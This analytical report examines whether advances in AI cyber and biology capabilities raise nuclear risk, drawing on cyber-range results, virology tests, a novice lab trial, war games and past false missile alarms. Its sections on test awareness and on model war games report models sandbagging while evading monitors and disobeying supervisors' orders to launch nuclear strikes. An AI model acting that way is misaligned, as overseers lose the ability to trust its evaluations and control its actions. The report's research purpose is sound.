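AISI built the Zero Energy range to be harder, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes separate corporate, management and research areas, with automated protection on the machines. The models were given one goal, to take control of the research area, and had to work out how to achieve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models succeeded in every completed run. According to Mathur, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6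 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about eleven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra.

Chance can't explain 12 successes in 12 runs, since the same kind of interval puts the true rate above 73 per cent. The doubts are about how closely the range resembles a real target. Besides the setup error that started the models too far inside, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network had no cloud services, real users or security team. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes his warning that the test gives no evidence that a model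 could evade a capable security team. Such a team would have had most of a day to notice a typical attack, and nobody has published a test of whether it would.

### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI also gives models a set of smaller, self-contained tasks, each with an estimate of how long an expert would need. Six would each take an expert at least eight hours. From a model's results, AISI estimates its "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a given reliability, here 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

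In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, which implies growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they are part of a new, faster trend.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. This agreement gives the estimates some support, but Lyptus used METR's method, so they may share its faults.

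The main problem is that the tests have become too easy. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models in its May analysis solved nearly all the long tasks. AISI could still calculate a horizon only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy used 73 million. AISI had also timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The direction of the trend is well supported, but the difference between four months and six is too uncertain to carry much weight in planning.

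Cyber ability is also spreading faster to models that anyone can download. AISI found that the best of these now trail the leading models by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. A shorter lag reduces the extra danger from stolen model weights, but it also shortens the time for which safeguards on the leading models can delay misuse.

### Virology questions

Biology tests have mostly measured what a model knows. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, and human experts score 21.6 per cent. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on a revised version that makes shortcuts harder, so clever guessing probably doesn't explain the result.

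On other tests, the newer model knew modestly more about human pathogens but did worse in molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. Earlier in the year, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* had already described GPT-5.6 Sol as highly capable across all its biology tests. Biology scores have therefore risen to a high level over several years, without a jump in late 2026 like the one on Zero Energy.

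A score of 61 per cent is hard to translate into risk. Success on a cyber range is close to the harmful act, but a correct virology answer matters only if someone can use it in a laboratory. SecureBio's scores also exclude questions the model refused to answer, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on that practical step comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, run in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and the leading AI models, with their safety filters off, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Participants worked without instructions for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the process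 of making a virus from its genetic code. The virus was harmless. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference well within what chance could produce.

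The trial turned out to be too small to rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. There were so few successes that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A factor of 1 means no effect, so the interval includes both a small handicap and a sizeable gain. If 10 per cent of novices could complete a task without AI, about 14 per cent could complete it with AI at the central estimate, and about 26 per cent at the top of the interval.

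Some partial results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. The same people appear at one stage after another, so the 22 comparisons are far from independent and are weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would be.

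The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models do not have a very large effect on people with this little experience. It is weaker evidence about late-2026 models, and no comparable laboratory trial of those models appears to be public. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many biologists doubt that AI advice can turn a novice into a capable attacker, because much laboratory skill is tacit. People learn it by watching and practising, and find it hard to put into words. For example, an experienced worker can see that cells look unhealthy without being able to list the signs.

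Several findings from the trial fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it shows people what to do. Participants who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined between the second and eighth weeks.

But the trial's low completion rate is a poor guide to how much the need for tacit skill will protect against later models. Growing cells was expected to depend most on tacit skill, yet more than half of the novices managed it even without AI. Assembling DNA went much worse, and the AI group struggled partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could correct those mistakes even if its users had no more manual skill.

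Trained people are also a concern. Hong and colleagues suggest that they can spot a wrong answer and ask better follow-up questions, which would let them get more from the same model. Automation could weaken the objection further if machines did more of the bench work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless stand-in organisms. The test took place in simulation, however, without the spills and contamination that can occur in a real laboratory.

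The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and its materials and simplified the DNA task. Tacit skill remains a barrier, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as fixed.

### Biological design tools and DNA screening

Besides general-purpose models, scientists use specialised AI tools that predict or design proteins and other biological molecules. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reviewed 57 leading tools for their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They put 13 in the group of greatest concern, and 8 of those were fully open, so anyone could obtain and modify them. The index rates what the tools might contribute to misuse and doesn't measure how much they have helped anyone so far.

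A specialised biological tool, such as a new protein model, could raise biological risk without affecting hacking, so risks in the two fields may not always have a common cause. General-purpose models might still connect them. Specialised tools are often hard to install and run, and a model that writes good software could do that work for someone who lacks the skill. SecureBio tests a related ability by asking models to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. GPT-6.2 Astra did this well and sometimes exceeded the published results. Progress in programming, which also drives progress in hacking, could therefore raise biological risk indirectly.

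Biosecurity and cybersecurity can use the same method of defence. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI design tools to create altered versions of proteins of concern on a computer. The software that DNA companies use to screen orders couldn't reliably recognise them. The researchers handled this as a security team would handle a software flaw, telling the software's makers before the public and helping them write a patch. The patched programs caught far more of the altered versions that seemed likely to work, though a few still got through.

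The study took place entirely on computers, so it didn't establish that the altered proteins would have been dangerous. It does show that a software update can sometimes fix a weakness in biosecurity quickly. A patch for screening software has to reach far fewer organisations than a patch for a web browser, but it doesn't help with companies that don't screen their orders.

General-purpose models can now attempt to defeat screening too. On SecureBio's test of this ability, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8 per cent, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8. An early version with only its outer filters switched off refused 2.1 per cent of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The model's refusals had become a much weaker safeguard while its underlying ability had barely changed, so a capability score alone would not have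 revealed the problem.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic declared

Developers' own risk ratings show the same uneven movement. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In August 2025 it treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. By the summer of 2026 it was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the company's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra is also Critical in cybersecurity but remains High in biology and chemistry, the same level as GPT-5 more than a year earlier.

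Outside tests support the change in the cyber rating. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported that success on its easy challenges rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and on medium challenges from 15 to 30 per cent. These challenges use current, real products with no planted flaws. The 15 hardest were still unsolved when Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

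Anthropic also judges its models differently in cybersecurity and biology. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company restricted Mythos Preview in April because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. In biology, Anthropic still places its later model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2, the threshold for replacing rare expert talent.

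The levels in these ratings measure different things in each field. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for a novice, while its Critical level in cybersecurity concerns a model that can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Nobody has shown that the distance from High to Critical is equal in the two fields, and a company could make capabilities in the two fields appear to rise together by redefining one of the levels. The ratings also rest partly on the kinds of test already described, so they aren't fully separate evidence. They are mainly useful for showing that the developers, who can see more than outsiders, don't treat a cyber breakthrough as proof of a biological one.

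### Whether one general ability lies behind both

A simple way to picture a shared cause is to write a model's score in a field as

score = starting level + (weight × general ability) + field-specific ability

A general advance in AI raises scores on both cyber and biology tests if general capability contributes heavily to each. The scores can diverge if it contributes little in one field, or if field-specific training matters more.

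There is good evidence that AI models have some general ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), found that a single component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models on a set of standard tests of subjects such as general knowledge, reasoning and programming. The tests did not cover dangerous work in biology or hacking. AISI similarly regards cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

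Biology and cyber scores have both risen over time, so they would be correlated even if the two capabilities were unrelated, and the correlation is weak evidence of a link. A better check is whether models that are unusually good at hacking for their release date are also unusually good at biology. Researchers can't yet check this with public data for the hardest tests, because AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models.

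The changes between the two Astra models provide rougher evidence. In OpenAI's test on recently disclosed browser flaws, reported by Infobae, the success rate rose from 31.5 to 53.5 per cent. The virology score rose by about three points, and two other biology scores fell. A single general ability that contributed about equally to performance in both fields would not easily produce that pattern.

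Part of the contrast comes from how the tests are scored. If a model completes each of 32 independent steps with probability p, it finishes the whole attack with probability p³². This is 3 per cent when p is 0.90, 38 per cent when p is 0.97 and 72 per cent when p is 0.99. Small, steady gains in reliability at each step can therefore look like a sudden breakthrough on a cyber range. A virology test gives credit for each question, so the same improvement would barely show. Biology could show a similar apparent jump if models began carrying out long laboratory workflows and became reliable enough at each step.

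A new frontier model is probably best understood as a common cause of risk in both fields, with a strong effect on cyber operations at present and a weaker one on biology. An analyst who uses the shared-cause model should give each field its own multiplier and should not automatically raise the biological estimate after a cyber result.

### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that a model performs on a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Researchers call a test valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The Federation of American Scientists wants governments to support better tests of this kind. A newer threat to validity is that models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

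OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, without its monitors detecting it. Researchers had pushed the model to evade the monitors in these tests, so the result isn't evidence that it does so unprompted. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better at evading some of the monitoring.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately holds back on a test, would cast more doubt on a flat biology score than on a successful cyberattack. A model can't fake a successful attack on Zero Energy, so the cyber results still show its minimum capability, which is how AISI describes them, according to Engadget. But a model could produce a flat biology score by sandbagging. thezvi raises this concern about GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, though he doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating in biology.

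If the flat scores came from sandbagging, the model would have to hide its ability in biology while showing it in hacking, which arguably alarms its developers more. That seems unlikely, and nobody has published direct evidence of it. The possibility is still a reason to trust the cyber gains more than the apparent lack of gains in biology. Trials that measure what people achieve with a model would help, although a model could sandbag in those too.

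### Why nuclear command has no public test

No public test measures how a new AI model changes the danger of a mistaken or unauthorised nuclear launch, partly because of secrecy. AISI was able to build a realistic company network because thousands of people know how such networks work. Few people know the details of a nuclear warning system, and a government that published an accurate copy would help its enemies. Cooling Tower shows that models can get through some industrial networks, but outsiders can't tell how closely a nuclear network resembles it.

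It is also unclear what a test of AI in nuclear command should measure. An exercise on a cyber range has an obvious end point, and researchers running a laboratory trial can count how many participants grew the cells. In nuclear command, the right decision depends on whether an attack is real, what the opponent intends and what the leader knows at the time. AI might influence that decision by summarising intelligence badly or by making an adviser too confident, so a test would have to assess the people as well as the model.

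Testing is even harder when the events are rare. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that a warning system wrongly reports an attack less than once in 100,000 cases, the tester would need about 300,000 realistic cases without an error. There have been only a handful of serious false alarms and no large nuclear attack, so testers would have to invent nearly all those cases.

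After more than 100 experts met at Asilomar, California, in April 2026, Herzog and colleagues argued that AI companies may notice a new ability first but need weapons and conflict experts to judge whether it creates a concrete danger. Such cooperation has already produced tests with published scores in cyber operations and biology. For nuclear decisions, researchers have had to study how people and AI models behave in imaginary crises.

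## Experiments and war games on crisis decisions

In a war game, players decide what to do in an imaginary crisis, and the organisers record their decisions. The organisers can repeat the same crisis many times and change one fact for some of the players to see what difference it makes. Such games are the closest thing to experimental evidence on a link between the fields, and the most useful example concerns cyberattacks on nuclear command.

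### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game that 580 people played in 115 teams, at places ranging from the US Naval War College to Stanford University. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, with members taking roles such as head of state and minister of defence. An equally strong neighbour, also nuclear-armed, had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. After writing a plan, most teams moved on to a harsher scenario in which the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams chose from sixteen actions and explained their plans in writing, and each player filled in a survey. Nobody played the neighbour, so every team faced the same crisis whatever it had decided earlier.

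The teams differed only in what they read in two handouts. Some learned that they had an "exploit", a new way into the neighbour's nuclear command. It had a high probability of success and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Some learned, in almost the same words, that they had a vulnerability that would let the neighbour do this to them. The researchers randomly assigned teams the exploit, the vulnerability, both or neither.

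| Team had | Nuclear alert after the uprising | Used the exploit after the invasion | Used nuclear weapons after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

After the uprising, most teams relied on diplomacy and sanctions, and none used nuclear weapons. After the invasion, 85 per cent launched air attacks and 81 per cent put nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

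### Confidence and fear

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and after the invasion they were the least likely to go on alert. Entanglement theory holds that a government may be tempted to use nuclear weapons early if it fears losing control of them. If that fear were the main danger, these teams should have been the quickest to strike. In the surveys, 60 per cent of their players after the uprising and 48 per cent after the invasion said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

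All the nuclear use came from teams that had the exploit. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 and 11 per cent correspond to about six and three teams. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from the half of the teams that had it would be (1/2)⁹, or about 1 in 500. The difference between six and three teams is much weaker evidence of a real effect, and the differences in alert rates after the uprising could easily be due to chance.

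When Schneider and colleagues asked players why they had used the exploit, the most common answer was that they wanted to limit the neighbour's ability to launch a nuclear attack. In the invasion scenario, 43 teams wrote plans for a "counterforce" campaign, meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty of them planned to use the cyber exploit for it, another 19 planned to combine the exploit with other attacks, such as air strikes or special operations, and only four planned to do without the exploit. Many teams seem to have thought that the exploit made it briefly safe to attack the other side's nuclear weapons.

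The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. The teams without the exploit are better evidence of this than the teams with it, who had some reason for confidence because their handout said it would probably work. After the invasion, a little over 30 per cent of the teams without the exploit included one in their plans anyway, although they had no information suggesting that it existed. Players also tended to trust their own exploit more than they worried about the neighbour's, although the two descriptions were nearly identical. Some teams planned to repair their vulnerability even though the handout said they didn't know where it was.

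The result changes the emphasis of the cyber-nuclear cascade but does not refute it. Acton is mainly concerned with how a government reacts when it finds an intruder in its nuclear networks. Some teams in the game knew they were vulnerable, but their nuclear command never came under cyberattack, and the game ended before the neighbour could respond to anything they did. The game therefore provides evidence about the attacker's half of the cascade, but how the leaders under attack would react is still unknown. Between 82 and 92 per cent of the teams with an exploit used it in the worse crisis, many because they thought it less provocative than other options.

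The game contained no AI, but its result suggests one way better AI hacking could raise nuclear risk. More governments might acquire an exploit of this kind, or wrongly believe they had one. AI could also help defenders fix these vulnerabilities, which might reduce the risk, because uncertainty tended to make players in the game more careful.

### Delegation and automation as answers to vulnerability

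Vulnerability also led some teams to try to protect their ability to retaliate by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons ("predelegation") or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. The order meant that a cyber intrusion alone could have started a nuclear war. Other teams hoped that threatening an automatic response would discourage the neighbour from using its exploit.

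Schneider and colleagues found these choices in the written plans but don't report how often they occurred, so the game shows only that some players found the idea attractive. The result is still important because a measure that makes a deliberate first strike less tempting can make an accidental launch more likely, and a count of nuclear attacks in a game with no accidents would miss that.

The researchers recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more routes between command posts, so that an attacker can't be confident of disabling everything at once. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, but that complex and entangled ones increase the potential for unintended escalation. Extra routes therefore reduce the risk of deliberate escalation but may add to the risk of unintended escalation,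 much as Perrow's followers would expect of backups.

### Trust in a machine's advice

Keeping a person in charge of the launch decision can still be risky if that person trusts the software too readily. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied this kind of trust with a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants completed an identification task in a national security setting with help from a human or an AI system. The researchers varied details such as whether the helper was described as highly competent.

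People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and general trust in AI also affected the results. One worry is that a short introduction to an AI system could leave an officer knowing enough to rely on it but too little to suspect its mistakes.

A more accurate machine can lead to more uncaught errors if people trust it more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system misreads 2 signals in 100 and officers catch 90 per cent of its mistakes, so 0.2 errors per 100 signals get through. A better system misreads only 1 in 100, but the officers come to trust it and catch only 70 per cent of its mistakes. Now 0.3 errors per 100 signals get through, 50 per cent more than before.

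Members of the public answering a survey are poor stand-ins for officers in a warning centre. Research on "algorithm aversion" finds that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise, which could reduce automation bias in a nuclear crisis. A later experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce the bias in military personnel, but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

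Expertise doesn't remove the problem, however. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine cases involving cars, airliners and American air defence, and warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI lies in human-machine teams. A promise that a human will make the decision is therefore less reassuring than it appears, because it doesn't specify how thoroughly that person will check the machine's output.

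### Early war games with language models

Researchers have also put language models in the place of the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 one-day turns. The copies could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. Each simulation began in peacetime, just after an invasion, or just after a cyberattack.

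All five models escalated in some form, often by building up arms and in rare cases by using nuclear weapons. Most of them also escalated when the world began at peace, so their escalation after the cyberattack opening can't simply be put down to the cyberattack or taken as evidence of a link between cyber and nuclear risk.

These models are now several generations old, and one of the five had not had the usual safety training. The problem seems to persist in newer models, however. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. The study found similar results, and stronger reasoning didn't reduce the danger. Some models in the simulations disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

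Neither study shows whether people would have done better. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) addressed that in *Human vs. Machine* by giving models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes a more cautious finding, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario. The cautious version is safer to rely on, because a model that reacts strongly to small changes in the scenario has no single level of aggression to compare with that of people.

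### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On every turn both sides chose in secret from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. Actions at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating to a more severe option.

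The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level. A model's game against its own copy counts twice, once for each side.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that 95 per cent of games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones aimed at military targets. That figure may be a little too high, because it counts every option from a limited strike upwards, including two that are only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident turned a lesser choice into an all-out attack.

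Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The furthest any model retreated was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

Part of this pattern is explained by the rules, which gave models good reason to escalate if they treated the exercise as a game to win. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so a side was penalized for restraint whenever its opponent escalated. The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. One warned that backing down would lead allies to defect, and another said that success required "decisive nuclear action".

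But the rules don't explain why the models behaved so differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond the mildest nuclear signal. In the same scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Payne suggests GPT-5.2's restraint came from its safety training, though he acknowledges outsiders can't confirm this. A defence ministry that replaced one model with another might therefore get quite different advice on the same crisis.

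### Comparing the models with people

It is tempting to set Payne's 95 per cent beside the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons after the invasion, and conclude that AI models are ten times as dangerous. The two games are too different for that. Human teams in the invasion scenario made one plan each, while Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns with two decisions in each, or about 31 decisions a game. If every decision carried an independent 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the share of games that included it would be

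1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 95 per cent.

The match with Payne's figure is a coincidence, and human players who held back once would probably hold back again. But the calculation shows how much such a rate depends on how many chances players get. The human teams also had no opponent, and no rule awarded them territory for escalating.

The players' reasons are a better basis for comparison. Many human players described nuclear use as something to avoid almost whatever the consequences. One wrote that his colleagues had "overruled and impeached" him as head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. In the models' explanations, limited nuclear strikes were mostly a tool like any other, and the real barrier was all-out war. Payne thinks the models may lack the fear that restrains human leaders, but he acknowledges that eighty years without nuclear use may have made the human taboo look stronger than it is.

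Researchers saw a similar contrast before language models existed. Rivera and colleagues cite Emery's earlier finding that war games relying heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because the programs didn't account for moral and other non-material harms.

### Evidence on decision compression

The claim that AI compresses decisions has two parts: that AI leaves leaders with less time to check information, and that leaders with less time make more dangerous choices. None of these experiments tests the first part, because none compares the time people have with and without AI. The direction isn't obvious either. The time left for checking a missile warning is roughly

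time to impact − time to detect − time to assess − time to send the order.

In an invented example, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, detection takes 3, assessment 10 and sending the order 7, which leaves the leader 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to 4 minutes, the leader gains 6. AI would shorten the time to decide only if something else changed, for example if the military set an earlier deadline because the assessment arrived sooner, or if an opponent's faster operations made waiting seem dangerous.

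Payne's games have some bearing on the second part. Nine had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a fixed deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline would win. GPT-5.2's behaviour differed most between the two kinds of game. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It won none of the games without a deadline and 75 per cent of those with one. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated about as far in both kinds of game.

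This is weaker evidence for decision compression than it appears, because the deadline limited the number of turns without reducing the models' time to think or their chance to check a report. They followed the same steps of reflection and forecasting on each turn, but the losing side now knew when it would lose. The deadline games also used different stories, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. A race for mineral deposits best isolates the deadline, because it involved no threat to national survival. GPT-5.2 still escalated to at least a limited nuclear strike in both of its games in that scenario, but two games is a very small sample.

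The results support the narrower warning that a model that seems restrained in an open-ended test may recommend extreme measures when the user says time is running out. Anyone testing models for military use should therefore try both open-ended and time-pressured prompts. Decision compression, the idea that AI leaves human leaders less time to decide, is plausible but has not been tested directly. A suitable experiment would give teams the same crisis and randomly vary how long they had and whether an AI system advised them. If AI did harm mainly through lost time, giving the advised teams more time should remove most of the effect.

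### Players, stakes and prompts

The 580 players in the human game were more varied than the usual student sample. More than half were senior professionals, and about one in six had nuclear expertise. But 71 per cent were American, and many were recruited through military colleges, universities or conferences. Their choices are weak evidence of how Russian or Chinese leaders would behave. Group decisions may also have held back the boldest players. A cabinet in the game could overrule its head of state, whereas an American president can order a nuclear launch even if every adviser objects.

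No lives are at stake in a war game, which could bias the results in either direction. Players might take risks that would terrify them in office, or they might act responsibly because a researcher is reading their plan. The length and discussion of a war game do seem to hold people's attention. When the same crisis was run as both a game and a survey, 97.5 per cent of game players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of survey respondents. This is a reason to trust the game more than survey experiments such as Horowitz and Kahn's, though the game doesn't recreate the fear of a real crisis.

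Simulations with language models are easy to repeat but have other weaknesses. A small change in wording may change the outcome, and Rivera and colleagues caution that their own prompts probably affected what the models did. The language used may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and examines whether cultural associations in another language, such as Japanese, can strengthen a model's restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Researchers will have to keep repeating such tests, since OpenAI's latest models have already surpassed the one Payne used.

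The larger difficulty with these experiments is that, as Payne himself says, nobody proposes to let a language model order a nuclear launch. A model is much more likely to summarise intelligence or draft options for a person who then decides. The danger then depends on what the model recommends and how readily the person accepts it. Rivera and Payne studied models' recommendations with no person involved, and Horowitz and Kahn studied people's acceptance of recommendations outside a nuclear crisis. An experiment that combined the two would be better evidence of real risk than another tournament between models. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* similarly urges governments to fund experimental war games on how AI influences people who face hard decisions.

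None of these studies adds a disease outbreak to the crisis, so they offer no evidence on the links between biology and nuclear command. Governments may have privately run games that do. Researchers could easily extend Schneider and colleagues' design by telling some teams that an unexplained illness had appeared at their missile bases and leaving others with healthy crews. They could then see whether players blamed the neighbouring state for the illness, and whether those who also had a cyber exploit were quicker to use it.

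## Incidents that crossed from one field to another

A real incident can prove that problems in one field can cause problems in another, which no model or war game can do, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this will happen. The oldest well-documented cases come from nuclear warning systems, where faulty information from computers and sensors led officers to prepare for attacks that weren't happening.

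### False missile warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters for missile warning, showed a massive Soviet attack. Software simulating such an attack for a test of NORAD's computers had got into the live display. The false attack also appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and the airborne command post from which a president could direct a nuclear war took off without the president aboard. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many accounts still repeat this, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

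Officers recognised the error by comparing the display with the sensor data. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data by routes that bypassed NORAD's computers, so staff there noticed the contradiction within a minute. An emergency conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Brown took this as proof that the system corrected its errors before they could spread.

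But the news reached Moscow. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote secretly to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert, and an official would not rule out such a chain reaction.

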